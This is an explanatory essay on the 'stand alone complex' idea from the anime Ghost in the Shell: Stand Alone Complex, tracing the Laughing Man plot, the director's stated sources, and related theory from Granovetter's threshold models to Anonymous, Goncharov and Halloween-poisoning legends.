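# The Stand Alone Complex: Copycat Behavior Without an Original

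## What happens in the Laughing Man case?

A stand alone complex is a pattern in which unconnected people act alike, as if following a leader or a plan, although no one coordinates them and the figure they imitate may never have existed. The term comes from *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex*, an animated television series based on a manga by Masamune Shirow. Kenji Kamiyama wrote and directed the series for the Japanese studio Production I.G. The first season ran in Japan from October 2002 to October 2003, and the second, *2nd GIG*, from January 2004 to January 2005.

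The story takes place in Japan in 2030, after two more world wars. Many people have a cyberbrain, a brain with machinery in it that connects directly to the network. Jones (2020) explains in *Ghost Whispers*, a master's thesis on the series, that people can store and send memories through this connection, but a skilled hacker can also use it to plant false memories or take over the body. The characters call this ghost-hacking, where "ghost" means a person's mind or self. Public Security Section 9, the police unit headed by Daisuke Aramaki, deals with such crimes. Major Motoko Kusanagi, whose whole body is artificial, leads the unit in the field. Togusa, a former police detective with few implants, does much of the investigative work.

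Twelve of the first season's 26 episodes follow the Laughing Man case, and the other fourteen tell separate stories. The twelve reveal the case in roughly reverse order, starting with a police scandal and then moving to the medical scandal behind it. The case is easier to follow in chronological order.

### From a suppressed medicine to a disbanded police unit

Cyberbrain sclerosis is a disease that afflicts people with cyberbrains. It could be treated with the cheap Murai Vaccine or with a much more expensive therapy using micromachines, tiny devices that work inside the body. A board headed by Dr. Hisashi Imakurusu refused to approve the vaccine. The micromachine companies and their friends in government then kept quiet about how well the vaccine worked, which protected the market for the costlier treatment. A few prominent citizens secretly got the vaccine anyway, including Imakurusu after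 he developed the disease.

A young hacker named Aoi came across the scandal on the network. He abducted Ernest Serano, the chief executive of the micromachine company Serano Genomics, and tried to make him confess on live television. The fan-edited Ghost in the Shell Wiki dates the incident to 3 February 2024. Kodansha, the manga's publisher, gives the same date for the broadcast in its *Official report of the “Ghost in the Shell”* (2024), an account of an anniversary screening.

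Aoi became famous for the way he hid his face. He hacked the cameras and the bystanders' artificial eyes in real time, so that everyone saw a cartoon logo in place of his head. The logo was a smiling figure in a cap, encircled by a line about pretending to be a deaf-mute from J. D. Salinger's novel *The Catcher in the Rye*. Many witnesses who had seen his real face could afterwards remember only the logo. Serano went free after promising to tell the truth about the vaccine.

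Serano did not tell the truth the hacker had demanded. A wave of blackmail then hit the industry, and its targets included six major micromachine companies. According to Production I.G's *The Laughing Man*, the studio's summary of a feature-length version from 2005, people speculated that no series of attacks since the war had struck so many corporations. Investigators knew the culprit was a very good hacker, but could not establish his age, sex, nationality or purpose, or whether he had an accomplice. After the attacks, he did nothing for years.

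The case reopens in 2030, when Yamaguchi, a detective on the police's Laughing Man task force, calls Togusa about suspicious activity among his superiors. Yamaguchi dies before they can meet, but he leaves behind photographs that Togusa works out were not taken with a camera. They come from "interceptors", devices made by Serano Genomics that record whatever a person sees. Someone in the police had illegally implanted them in members of the task force. After Section 9 leaks the story, the police chief calls a press conference and blames a subordinate. The Laughing Man then breaks his silence, speaking through an official whose cyberbrain he has hijacked. He calls the proceedings a farce and threatens to "remove" the police chief unless the full truth comes out. Dozens of people try to kill the chief at his next public appearance.

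Section 9 opens its own investigation. Togusa starts from the Salinger quotation and guesses that the hacker is after something that exists only on paper. He finds that a list of people who secretly received the vaccine has vanished from the health ministry. This leads him to the Sunflower Society, which has records of the treatments, just as a government narcotics squad arrives to kill its members and recover the list. The squad later kills Imakurusu too. By then the evidence points to Secretary-General Kaoru Yakushima, a politician of the ruling party. Because the prime minister has an election to win, he lets military commandos destroy Section 9 and exposes Yakushima only after the vote. In IMDb's synopsis of the last episode, Serano is on his way to testify when he lifts his car door handle and hears a bomb beeping.

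### Who acts under the name

Several quite different parties are "the Laughing Man" at one time or another, and they have little in common besides the logo.

| Who | What they knew | What they wanted | What they copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the file that Aoi found | The corruption in the industry | Unknown | Unknown |
| Aoi | What the file contained | A public confession from Serano | The file's accusation |
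| Companies and politicians | The truth about the vaccine | Profit, public support, cover | The name, the logo, the attack on companies |
| Police leadership | That their case hid a scandal | A culprit other than themselves | Nothing; they put forward a false Laughing Man |
| Would-be assassins | What had been broadcast | To join the demand for the truth | The threat against the police chief |
| The public | The image and the rumors | Fashion, protest, sometimes money | The logo |
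| Kusanagi | Aoi's own memories | Serano's testimony | Aoi's appearance and his first crime |

Aoi did less than his reputation suggests. Jones counts the abduction of Serano as Aoi's only crime and attributes all the blackmail to other people. That is probably a little generous, since Production I.G treats the hijacked press conference of 2030, which came with a death threat, as the work of the same hacker. According to Ghost in the Shell Wiki, the media chose the name "Laughing Man" because of the Salinger quotation on the logo (Salinger also wrote a short story called "The Laughing Man"). Aoi had based the drawing on the emblem of a coffee chain.

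Aoi learned of the scandal from a file he found deep in the network, not through his own detective work, and the abduction was a spontaneous response to it. He spent years afterwards trying to learn where the file had come from and never did, so the first person to make the accusation remains unidentified, and that person may have heard it from somebody else. These details come from the fan encyclopedia. According to IMDb's synopsis, Aoi also discovered the vaccine affair by accident while diving in the network, but the synopsis doesn't mention an author. The encyclopedia also credits Aramaki with a theory that stray code on the network had grown into an artificial intelligence, which then brought the file to Aoi's attention. Its editors have flagged that line as unverified, so it is best left out of any account of what the series establishes.

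The blackmailers, a group inside the government, are the easiest imitators to explain. After seeing the uproar over the broadcast, they sabotaged companies and used the Laughing Man's imagery so that the press would blame him. Companies and politicians both gained from this, and the people behind the cover-up were now exploiting a protest against it. Because the blackmailers had a plan and a ringleader, Yakushima, this part of the case is an ordinary conspiracy rather than a stand alone complex.

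The police need a suspect and settle on Ei Nanao, a former Serano Genomics programmer with an anti-corporate past. Section 9 suspects that the investigators are using him as a decoy to protect someone higher up. When its officers move in to arrest him, they find a mannequin and signs that Nanao has been watching the police through the interceptors in their eyes.

The attack on the police chief in episodes 5 and 6 is the series' first example of the pattern it is named after. Some of the violence has a technical explanation. In the Toonami Wiki's summary of episode 6, Nanao releases a delayed-effect virus that seems to affect only the chief's security detail, and Section 9's technicians rush to write a vaccine. Then civilians in the crowd also begin to attack. According to the Ghost in the Shell Wiki, 39 people were arrested, and none of them showed any trace of influence by the Laughing Man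 or anyone else. The police told the public that a hacker had forced them to attack.

The missing traces are a finding within the story, while the motive is more of an interpretation. Investigators supposed that the attackers had wanted to take part in the Laughing Man's campaign for the truth. If they were right, each attacker had seen the threat, believed that a campaign existed and decided alone to join it, without needing to know that others were coming. In fact there was no campaign, only one hacker who had just made a threat after six years of silence.

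Most people who used the logo had no such purpose. The first abduction set off a wave of graffiti, vandalism and extortion, and the Laughing Man became a pop-culture craze. In episode 9, Kusanagi visits a chat room where enthusiasts discuss the evidence and their theories about him. Aoi had wanted to force one executive to make one honest statement. He hated the craze and felt that it had made his gesture "phony", the word that the narrator of *The Catcher in the Rye* uses for whatever he despises. The logo has since spread outside the story to some extent. Kodansha reports that on 3 February 2024, people dressed as the Laughing Man turned up at the Shibuya crossing in Tokyo, where the fictional broadcast takes place.

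The last imitator is Kusanagi. In episode 23, disguised as the Laughing Man, she abducts Serano and takes him back to the café where the hacker had first seized him. The episode doesn't reveal her identity until the end, and the American broadcaster's episode guide, Adult Swim's *Ghost in the Shell*, describes the kidnapping as the hacker's return. Aoi had given Kusanagi his memories, and Section 9 staged the crime to get Serano to confirm his company's dealings with Yakushima. Serano explains that he broke his promise because he had been under house arrest the whole time, and he finally makes the confession that Aoi had tried to force from him in 2024.

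### The conversation in the library

In episode 26, Kusanagi meets Aoi in a vast library of printed books, where he has been hiding. Production I.G's guide, *Episode 26*, still calls him "the man who is thought to be the Laughing Man". In IMDb's synopsis, the two discuss philosophy and Aoi's reasons for acting as he did. Aoi brings up copies that exist without any original. Kusanagi names this "Stand Alone Complex" and describes a condition in which everyone is synchronized.

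The remark is significant because Aoi, whom everybody has been copying, had himself acted on a file by someone he could never trace. Aramaki then joins them and offers Aoi a job at Section 9. Aoi turns it down, saying he is not a team player and would rather stay and sort the books.

Jones finds a second stand alone complex in the same season, among the Tachikomas, the robot tanks that work for Section 9. Section 9 had disarmed them and sent them away because Kusanagi worried that they were developing too fast. After seeing the commandos attack Section 9 in episode 25, the three remaining tanks go looking for their colleague Batou and destroy themselves to save his life. Jones takes the definition of a stand alone complex from an official guidebook to the franchise, which describes many individuals who "all had the same idea independently". The tanks are a less convincing case than the 39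 attackers because the tanks travel together and can discuss what to do.

### The Individual Eleven and the Puppeteer

The attack on the police chief surprised everyone in the story. In *2nd GIG*, set two years later, an official tries to produce the same effect deliberately. Japan has taken in about three million Asian refugees as cheap labor, then left many of them without work. Tension is rising. Armed men calling themselves the Individual Eleven storm a skyscraper that houses the Chinese embassy and demand an end to the refugee policy. More people take up the name as the season goes on.

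Kazundo Gōda, head of the Cabinet Intelligence Service, is behind the group. He has released a virus that spreads its ideology from one cyberbrain to the next. The people it infects believe they are acting on an essay called "The Individual Eleven" by the political thinker Patrick Sylvestre, but Section 9 discovers that no such essay exists. Gōda has deliberately given the imitators an original that does not exist. He also stages failures in the government's handling of the refugees to push the conflict to a crisis.

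Unlike the 39 attackers, his followers are under an outside influence that an investigator can find, though they may feel that they reached their convictions alone. Gōda's control is also incomplete. Hideo Kuze, one of the infected, overcomes the virus, which Jones credits to the kindness of the refugees he lives among. Kuze then leads the refugees in a bid for independence that Gōda had not planned for. Kuze and Gōda are both dead by the end of the season.

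The television film *Solid State Society* (2006) takes the idea further. Section 9 hunts for the "Puppeteer", who seems to be behind the disappearance of about 20,000 abused children. It finds that the Puppeteer formed from the collective will of the bedridden old people in whose care the children have been placed, rather than being one person.

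## What does the term mean, and where did the idea come from?

Kusanagi names the phenomenon only in the last episode of the first season. The phrase had been the title of the series, and Kenji Kamiyama changed his mind about its meaning while writing the scripts. He described the change in Production I.G's *Kenji Kamiyama*, an interview he gave after finishing *2nd GIG*.

When Kamiyama chose the title, he was thinking about the trouble people could get into if they relied too heavily on the network. He gave the example of text messages. A network moves more information faster, but people who only exchange short texts tend to fill them out with presumptions and imagination. He worried that this could lead to "a sort of parallel information" and then to dangerous situations. He didn't explain how, but presumably he meant that people who receive the same scraps and make the same guesses can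 end up sharing a false picture without ever having discussed it. This first version of the idea didn't involve imitation or a missing original.

The title also refers to the show's two kinds of episodes. In Asahara's *Kenji Kamiyama on “Ghost in the Shell”* (2024), the director explains that "standalone" episodes tell a complete story, while "complex" episodes belong to the Laughing Man case. The title background was green for standalone episodes and blue for complex ones, so viewers could tell them apart.

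### Parallelization and the Tachikomas

"Parallelization" is Kamiyama's word for minds coming to hold the same information through a network. The Tachikomas, Section 9's robot tanks, do this literally. Section 9 merges their memories after each mission, so every tank remembers what all of them have done. Tazaki's essay on the tanks, *This Is My Body* (2024), notes that they can't work out which of them once met a girl during a hunt for a dog.

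Machines that share all their information ought to be interchangeable. But as Kamiyama went on writing, they developed personalities, and he came to believe that "true individuality would only stand out after parallelizing all of the information." On this view, the differences that remain after people share everything they can are really their own. He compared this with his own career, in which he had tried to copy Mamoru Oshii, the director of the 1995 film *Ghost in the Shell*, as completely as he could and had never quite managed it.

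In Fujimura's *Mamoru Oshii and Kenji Kamiyama in Conversation for the First Time* (2026), Oshii said that if each tank's memory goes into all the others, the original should disappear, along with the differences between the tanks. Kamiyama replied that the tanks have separate bodies, which always introduce discrepancies. Tazaki makes a similar argument from the tank that takes to reading paper books through its optical sensors, although it could download the text. Reading takes time, and a particular body has to do it. According to a caption in Fujimura's article, however, Batou was especially fond of one tank, which began to develop a sense of individuality, and parallelization then passed that memory to the rest. If that is right, copying spread individuality among the tanks as well as threatening it.

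The tanks are an imperfect model for human copycats, since they exchange exact memories while people exchange fragments and guess at the rest. Kamiyama draws little distinction between the two. By the end of the first season, he thought the phrase described human society in general. He concluded that information spreads and parallelizes, and that the phenomenon "actually exists". His summary of *2nd GIG* was gloomier: "good cause is seldom parallelized, and does not disseminate."

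He supported this second claim with impressions. He said that similar crimes recur, while people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, Jr. are hard to find, and that people all over the world had opposed going to war but fell silent once the firing started. He found the conclusion upsetting and looked for a counterexample while making the season, but could not find one that satisfied him. His own first season is arguably a partial counterexample, since the 39 people who attacked the police chief had apparently taken up a good cause, though by terrible means.

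Kamiyama has since become less sure who the good side is. He told Production I.G that the Laughing Man and Section 9 were fundamentally doing the same thing, trying to bring justice to an unseen crime, except that the hacker was an ordinary citizen with no authority to do it. Kodansha reports that at the anniversary screening in 2024, he said he had made the series from the side of people trying to overthrow a great evil with the internet as their weapon, but that his position had since reversed. He added that people now sometimes use the word "justice" to excuse bad behavior. In his view, audiences saw Section 9 as heroes in the early 2000s, but by the 2010s some people were calling them by a slang term for Japan's online right wing.

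### An extortion case, two books and a forum

On 18 March 1984, two days before Kamiyama's eighteenth birthday, two masked and armed men kidnapped Katsuhisa Ezaki, president of the food company Glico, from his home and demanded a ransom of one billion yen. He escaped after three days. In May, a group calling itself "The Monster With 21 Faces", after a villain in Edogawa Ranpo's detective novels, began writing to newspapers, claiming to have laced Glico products with potassium cyanide. Glico's products disappeared from shops, at a cost of more than five billion yen. In June the group announced that it forgave Glico, then targeted other food companies, including Morinaga. The letters stopped in 1985. People across Japan had seen the police sketch of the prime suspect, the "fox-eyed man", but nobody ever identified him, and the statute of limitations on the abduction ran out in March 1994.

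Kamiyama told Production I.G that he had wanted to retrace the Glico-Morinaga case and the political corruption scandals of the same decade, and to solve them, at least in his stories. Like the Glico-Morinaga case, the Laughing Man case has a kidnapped executive, a blackmail campaign that moves through an industry, a culprit with a name taken from fiction, a famous face that identifies no one, and then years of silence. The stand alone complex is part of the solution Kamiyama invented, in which the kidnapper and the blackmailers are different people with opposite aims, and the blackmailers use the kidnapper's fame. Nothing in the studio's account of the real crimes points to that solution.

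He took a type of person from J. D. Salinger. In the 2024 talk, he said that people who struggle with society have an affinity for conversation by text. He therefore expected someone like Holden Caulfield, the narrator of *The Catcher in the Rye*, to be both the main character of the coming online society and Section 9's strongest enemy. The line on the logo fits this idea more clearly when read with the rest of its passage, which Ghost in the Shell Wiki supplies. Holden imagines that if he pretended to be a deaf-mute, anyone with something to tell him would have to write it on a piece of paper. This was a fantasy of escape in 1951, but it resembles the text messaging people were using by the time the series aired.

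The hacker's name comes from Salinger's short story "The Laughing Man". In it, a young man known as the Chief looks after a club of New York boys and tells them a serial about a disfigured bandit, the Laughing Man. Each boy likes to imagine that he is the bandit's descendant, so Salinger had already written about a group of followers with an invented original. Kamiyama said he chose the story for a different reason, because a man who has trouble dealing with society fitted his image of the internet's protagonist. But his team certainly had the boys' club in mind. In the English dub, the patients at a rehabilitation center where Aoi once hid call him "Chief". According to the fan encyclopedia, the British design firm Terratag had to read the story before drawing the logo, and the logo's cap comes from the club's baseball games.

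The third influence was 2channel, an anonymous Japanese web forum. In 2024, Kamiyama said that watching faceless people discuss a common topic there had made it easy for him to see how the internet was spreading. He recalled that these discussions sometimes turned a person into a hero, and he adopted that kind of figure for the series. Of the influences he has named, this one is closest to the pattern, because a forum hero is faceless and strangers largely create his reputation.

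### Jameson, Osawa and Baudrillard

Commentators usually trace the idea to academic theory, but it is hard to tell how much of that theory comes from the series itself. IMDb's synopsis of the library conversation doesn't attribute Aoi's remark about copies without an original, or Kusanagi's reply, to any thinker. Ghost in the Shell Wiki's article on the franchise's philosophy likens the idea to "second-order simulacra" and links it to the work of Fredric Jameson and Masachi Osawa, but doesn't say which works or whether the characters cite them.

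Jameson was an American literary critic. His idea that fits best is the "vanishing mediator", something that brings about a change and then disappears once the change is complete. His main example was the sociologist Max Weber's account of Protestantism, in which religious discipline helped create a capitalist society that no longer needed the religion. Aoi similarly sets off the affair and then disappears, while other people carry on using the name.

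Osawa, a Japanese sociologist, studies where norms come from. He argues that when people interact, they produce an authority that seems to stand above them and determine what is valid or appropriate. This is a good description of the campaign the 39 attackers apparently thought they were joining. They believed it already existed, but it consisted mostly of their own acts. Kamiyama doesn't mention any of this in his account of the title, so the parallel may be more a viewer's insight than a source of the idea.

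Some fans also credit the idea to the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who used "simulacrum" for a copy that never had an original or has lost it. This is almost exactly Aoi's remark. A user of Anime Stack Exchange (2013) summarized Baudrillard's history of simulacra in three stages. In the Renaissance, the typical copy was a counterfeit passed off as the real thing. Industry then brought series of identical products from a production line. In the present stage, everything starts from a model designed for endless reproduction. A reply stated flatly that the series had borrowed its concept from Baudrillard. In another thread on the site, an answerer credited Baudrillard with the idea and Salinger with the inspiration. Neither answer cites any statement from the people who made the series.

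The wording is close enough that borrowing is quite possible, but if Baudrillard's scheme applies, "second-order" seems too narrow. The blackmailers who pose as Aoi fit the first stage, counterfeiting, because they imitate a real person. The craze for the logo looks like the second, mass production. Gōda's virus in *2nd GIG*, which makes people believe in an essay nobody wrote, belongs to the third.

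### Three definitions

The best-known definition once appeared on Wikipedia and is still on Ghost in the Shell Wiki. It begins with Kamiyama's phrase about people relying too heavily on the network, then goes well beyond anything he said in that interview. It likens a stand alone complex to the copycat crimes that follow serial murders or terrorist attacks, except that the originator is "merely a rumored figure" rather than a real person. It gives the example of a deadly fire, which wouldn't normally inspire anyone, but raises the risk of further arson if people start to believe that an arsonist set it. Libarynth's *Stand Alone Complex* reproduces the passage and credits Wikipedia. Because the passage opens with Kamiyama's words, readers could easily mistake the whole definition for his.

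The same passage also contains a weaker definition, in which unrelated but similar acts merely "create a seemingly concerted effort". Roe (2021), in *Does it Hold Up?*, a review for Anime News Network, describes a version of this, in which unconnected actions add up to a group effort without a ringleader. The guidebook definition that Jones relies on is another version, about individuals who had the same idea independently.

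| Definition | Who uses it | Why people act alike | Must the original be missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelization | Kamiyama, speaking to Production I.G | They hold the same information and fill its gaps with presumption | No |
| Strict | Ghost in the Shell Wiki, Libarynth | They imitate a figure who exists only in rumor | Yes |
| Loose | Roe; also the two wikis | Any reason other than a leader or a plan | No |

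Kamiyama's version is a theory of what causes the behavior, while the loose definition describes only how the result looks from outside. The loose definition is therefore easy to apply, sometimes too broadly. Ghost in the Shell Wiki applies the term to the teamwork of Section 9, a police unit with a chief and a shared mission. The person who started the second Stack Exchange thread had assumed that the idea came from economics and concerned people who solve the same problem without knowing of one another. That case fits the loose definition, even though nobody imitates anybody.

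Kamiyama doesn't seem to hold the strict view. In a 2017 interview with the anime site Full Frontal, he said WikiLeaks came close to what he and his colleagues had in mind when they worked out the meaning of the expression. WikiLeaks has a famous founder, so it would be a strange example of imitators following a rumor. The comparison makes more sense if he was thinking of information spreading through a network and separate people acting on it. He didn't elaborate, and one remark made fifteen years after the series began can't establish what he meant in 2002.

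### Was there an original Laughing Man?

Taken literally, the strict definition doesn't fit the Laughing Man case it describes, because Aoi existed and both the first abduction and the logo were his. *Cybernetic Incels*, in Typebar Magazine, still concludes that there was never a single or original Laughing Man, only a name and a logo that independent people took up. Ghost in the Shell Wiki's philosophy article makes the same claim.

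The file that prompted Aoi is weak support for the claim that the copycats had no original. It shows that he was not the first to make the accusation, but it doesn't settle whether he was the first Laughing Man, because whoever wrote the file didn't kidnap anyone. Even if Aoi is counted as a copy, the file still had an author, whether or not anyone can trace them.

Tazaki offers a more psychological defense. In a world where people can replay one another's memories, they lose track of which memories are their own. Some try to prove that they are distinct by insisting that they are the original Laughing Man, even though that identity is itself a copy of a copy. This might explain why someone would take another person's name, but it doesn't match the 39 attackers, who apparently wanted to join somebody else's effort and didn't claim to have started it.

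A better defense starts from what the imitators believed. The Laughing Man of public imagination had attacked a whole industry and extorted money from it, and was leading a campaign for the truth. No one in the story did all of that. The public had merged several people's acts into one career, and Aoi's six-year silence left that picture uncorrected. Similarly, in the arson example, there was a fire, but the arsonist people go on to imitate never existed. In Baudrillard's terms, the Laughing Man copies once had an original but had lost it.

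Most copycats, however, imitate a distorted image. Someone who imitates a notorious killer imitates the killer as portrayed in the newspapers, and that portrayal is always partly invented. If a distorted image is enough for there to be "no original", the strict definition no longer separates a stand alone complex from ordinary copycat crime, which was its whole purpose. What caused the events also counts against the claim that there was no original. Without Aoi's broadcast there would have been no logo to copy, and the crowd that attacked the police chief was responding to a threat that, according to Production I.G, came from the same hacker. Aoi also owns a "lefty's catcher's mitt", which Ghost in the Shell Wiki says is slang in the series for something that people believe in but that doesn't exist, though its editors have marked that line as unverified.

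*2nd GIG* comes closer to having no original, since the essay that inspires the Individual Eleven was never written. But Gōda planned the whole thing, so the case doesn't meet the definition's other requirement of having no leader. Neither season's main case meets both requirements.

The plot therefore supports the loose definition, as long as that definition includes Kamiyama's explanation of why people act alike. The 39 attackers fit his explanation because they relied on the same broadcast and apparently filled its gaps by imagining the same movement.

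## Can people copy something that never happened?

The 39 attackers in the series apparently joined a movement that existed only in their imaginations. A well-known sociological model shows how reasonable people could do this. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) examines choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. For example, a rioter is less likely to be arrested in a large crowd than in a small one. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0, whom Granovetter calls an instigator, will riot alone.

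In Granovetter's main example, each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody follows. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by a single person. He concludes that it is hazardous to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

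Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people have acted so far, F(n) will have acted by the next step, and the process stops when F(n) equals n. Granovetter assumes that people act on their perception of the situation, so n can also be the number they believe have acted. If a false report adds one imaginary act to the count, F(n + 1) people will have acted by the next step.

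### A false report in two crowds

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person acts once they believe that enough others have acted, and their thresholds run from 1 to 100. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody acts first. Then a false report spreads that one person has acted. The person with threshold 1 acts, everyone now believes that two people have acted, and the person with threshold 2 joins in. This continues until the last person acts, believing that 100 others have acted when only 99 have.

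Suppose instead that someone exposes the report as false after 40 people have acted. The next person needs to see 41 others and now sees only 40, so the spread stops. If people can also change their minds, the spread reverses. The fortieth person sees only 39 others and drops out, which leaves the thirty-ninth with 38, and so on until nobody is left.

If a second person with threshold 1 replaces the most reluctant person, whose threshold is 100, the thresholds become 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. This crowd also has no instigator and would stay still without the report. But the report sets off both people with threshold 1, which gives the person with threshold 2 two real acts to follow. Exposing the report as false at this point changes nothing, because the first two people each have the other as a reason to continue, and everyone after them can count enough real participants.

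People can copy something that never happened, and whether a correction stops them may depend on a detail of the crowd that no outsider could see. In the example, only the first one or two people act on the report alone, and almost everyone after them is mainly copying real people. The imaginary act may therefore explain how a wave of imitation began, but very little about why most of the participants joined.

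Chance, like a false report, can start a crowd that has no instigator. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people depart slightly from their thresholds at random. At the lower of the two main noise levels, someone who needs to see a quarter of the group act first still has about a 0.7 percent chance of acting when nobody has. These random acts can set off groups that would otherwise never have moved. Macy and Evtushenko call this "spontaneous instigation", and the effect is stronger in larger groups. Such a crowd does have an original, but that person may have acted on a whim and then left, so an investigator who can't find the first act can't assume there wasn't one.

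### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose the shops in a town sell out of candles in one afternoon. At least four things could have caused this, and they would look much the same to an outsider.

| Explanation | In the candle example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A power cut leaves everyone in the dark | People buy candles even if they know nothing about other buyers |
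| Ordinary copying | People see their neighbors carrying candles home | Buying spreads from one street to the next, starting with a real purchase |
| Copying a rumor | People hear, wrongly, that others are stocking up | Buyers had heard the report, and nobody had been stocking up when it began |
| Hidden coordination | A group agrees to empty the shops | Messages, payments or a division of tasks from before the event |

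Shared arbitrary details are often the best clue to copying or coordination. A power cut explains why people bought candles, but not why they all bought green ones. In the Laughing Man case, anger at the micromachine companies could have produced many separate protests, but it could not have led strangers to draw the same logo. An investigator can try to trace such a detail to its first appearance. Another useful test is to compare places that a report reached with places it didn't.

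The explanations can also overlap. A false broadcast that everybody sees is a shared cause of their responses, but those responses are also imitation, because people are reacting to news that somebody else has acted. The attack on the police chief seems to combine the two.

### A thesis on standalone complexes

In *Standalone complex*, a master's thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark, Lüthje (2012) tried to make the phrase a scholarly term. He defines a standalone complex as individuals pursuing the same goal at the same time without any organization, in a way that "gives the illusion of a combined effort". This is a version of the loose definition, since it doesn't require a missing original. Lüthje even says that one type needs a real starting point.

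In a "raid complex", many people hound a target until they get what they want or it stops being fun. Something the target did usually sets them off. A flash mob doesn't count, because its members arrange everything beforehand. In a "community complex", people gather around a shared interest without leaders, screening or a clear boundary between members and outsiders. In a "memetic complex", people separately produce variations on a joke or a format, such as captioned pictures of cats. Lüthje excludes memes that someone engineered to spread, although his list of examples includes a taxidermist's advertisement made to go viral.

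Lüthje's main example is Anonymous. The name comes from 4chan, a message board founded in 2003 where posts are signed "Anonymous" by default. He considers it a perfect standalone complex because it has no leaders, no real rules and no obligation to take part. In January 2008, people using the name began to harass the Church of Scientology, which was trying to remove a leaked video of the actor Tom Cruise from the internet. Prank calls and attacks on websites soon gave way to street protests. In *Anonymous in Context*, the anthropologist Coleman (2013) counts more than 7,000 protesters in 127 cities on 10 February. Lüthje gives a figure ten times higher, which he took from a talk by 4chan's founder.

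These protests were more organized than his definition allows. Fish, in *Mirroring the Videos of Anonymous*, describes one video that invited people to protest outside Scientology centers on 10 February and another that gave them 22 rules of conduct. Supporters kept uploading copies so that the videos would stay available despite complaints to YouTube. The protesters were therefore following real instructions. Coleman calls the protests "well organized" and rejects the idea that Anonymous is "random, shadowy or chaotic". Lüthje himself mentions a website for planning protests, and says that participants gave up illegal tactics on the advice of a longtime critic of the church.

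A later campaign looks more like Granovetter's model. In December 2010, Anonymous attacked the websites of companies that had stopped passing on donations to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. According to Hazlitt's *No Names, Many Histories*, a few individuals had first attacked PayPal's blog without telling the larger group. Someone in the chat room admitted to it, calling it a personal side project, but the message got lost in the argument, and the majority took up the cause anyway. In Coleman's *Our Weirdness Is Free*, a participant recalls watching the number of people in the chat channel climb from around 70 to more than 7,000. In Granovetter's model, people join when a count like this reaches their threshold. But this campaign began with a real attack, and a small group ran the chat servers and organized the operation.

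Anonymous does resemble the Laughing Man in having a name that anyone can use. Media theorist Marco Deseriis calls an alias adopted by both organized groups and individuals an "improper name", a term that MediaCommons' *Anonymous* borrows. The term fits both cases well, partly because it leaves open whether the people using the name are coordinating.

### Two surveys and a rival term

Lüthje also surveyed furries, who are fans of animal characters with human traits, and bronies, the mostly young, male fans of the cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. He posted five questions on fan forums for about three weeks from mid-December 2011 and received 49 usable replies from furries and 29 from bronies. He reasoned that conflicting opinions would support his claim that these communities are standalone complexes, while uniform answers would count against it.

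The answers conflicted. Twelve furries thought their community was too accepting of sexual deviance, while two implied that being a furry meant belonging to a group that wouldn't criticize you for choosing to be one. Ten bronies believed that a true fan lives by the show's lessons, but others asked only that people enjoy the show.

This is weak support, because members of churches and political parties disagree about such things too, and those organizations have leaders and membership lists. Lüthje had no formally organized group for comparison. He also didn't ask how people had joined, whom they had imitated or whether anyone had coordinated them. The replies do suggest that neither community has an agreed test of membership, which is one of his criteria. But the bronies, at least, have an obvious original, the television show.

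The term may also be unnecessary. Lüthje classes standalone complexes as a kind of emergence, in which many small actions add up to a pattern with properties of its own. Social scientists also use the term "spontaneous order" for orderly results that people produce without planning them. He concedes that a cynic could say these ideas already cover his subject, and replies that he only wants a name for one kind of emergence that is common online. On his definition, the cynic has the better argument, because Lüthje accepts that the same logic would describe music fads, fashions and political movements, and excludes them mainly to limit the scope of the thesis.

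The strict definition is arguably more useful because it requires a mistaken belief, which emergence does not. When people wear a path across a lawn, the path is a spontaneous order, but none of them has to think that a leader went first. In a strict stand alone complex, people act because they wrongly believe somebody else has already acted.

### A film, a poisoning and some clowns

*Goncharov* is a nonexistent 1973 Mafia film attributed to Martin Scorsese. Lantagne's *Goncharov (1973), Internet Folklore, and Corporate Copyright* traces it to a photograph of a boot label and then to a fake poster that a Tumblr user published on 18 November 2022. The poster named the cast and characters, and everyone who joined in afterwards accepted them. Within a day, users had made soundtracks, academic essays and fan fiction. Others invented scenes from the film, interviews with the cast and a review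 by the critic Gene Siskel.

People closely copied the details of an original poster, though the film itself did not exist. They found each other's posts through shared tags and collected the growing plot in at least two Google documents, so Lantagne slightly overstates the case in saying that they had no coordination and no knowledge of one another. Still, nobody assigned the work or decided in advance what the film would be about.

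*Goncharov* is almost a textbook simulacrum, but it doesn't meet the strict definition because the people who built it knew they were pretending. They were openly playing a game together, so there was no false belief to correct.

Folklorists call acting out a legend "ostension", and poisoned Halloween candy is a standard example. Americans have long warned one another about strangers who give poisoned sweets to trick-or-treating children. The sociologist Joel Best, who has collected such reports going back to 1958, has not found a confirmed case of a stranger killing a child this way. But in Texas in 1974, Ronald Clark O'Bryan gave his eight-year-old son candy laced with cyanide, hoping to collect on the boy's life insurance. He also gave poisoned candy to his daughter and three other children, none of whom ate it, and claimed the candy came from a house they had visited while trick-or-treating.

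O'Bryan had no accomplice and copied a crime that, as far as anyone has established, no stranger had committed. In that respect, his case comes very close to the strict definition. But he didn't have to believe in the poisoner, as long as the police did. This makes him more like the blackmailers in the series, who used the Laughing Man's imagery to shift the blame, than like the 39 attackers, although the blackmailers were imitating a real hacker rather than a figure of legend. O'Bryan was also only one man, and a stand alone complex needs a number of people acting alike.

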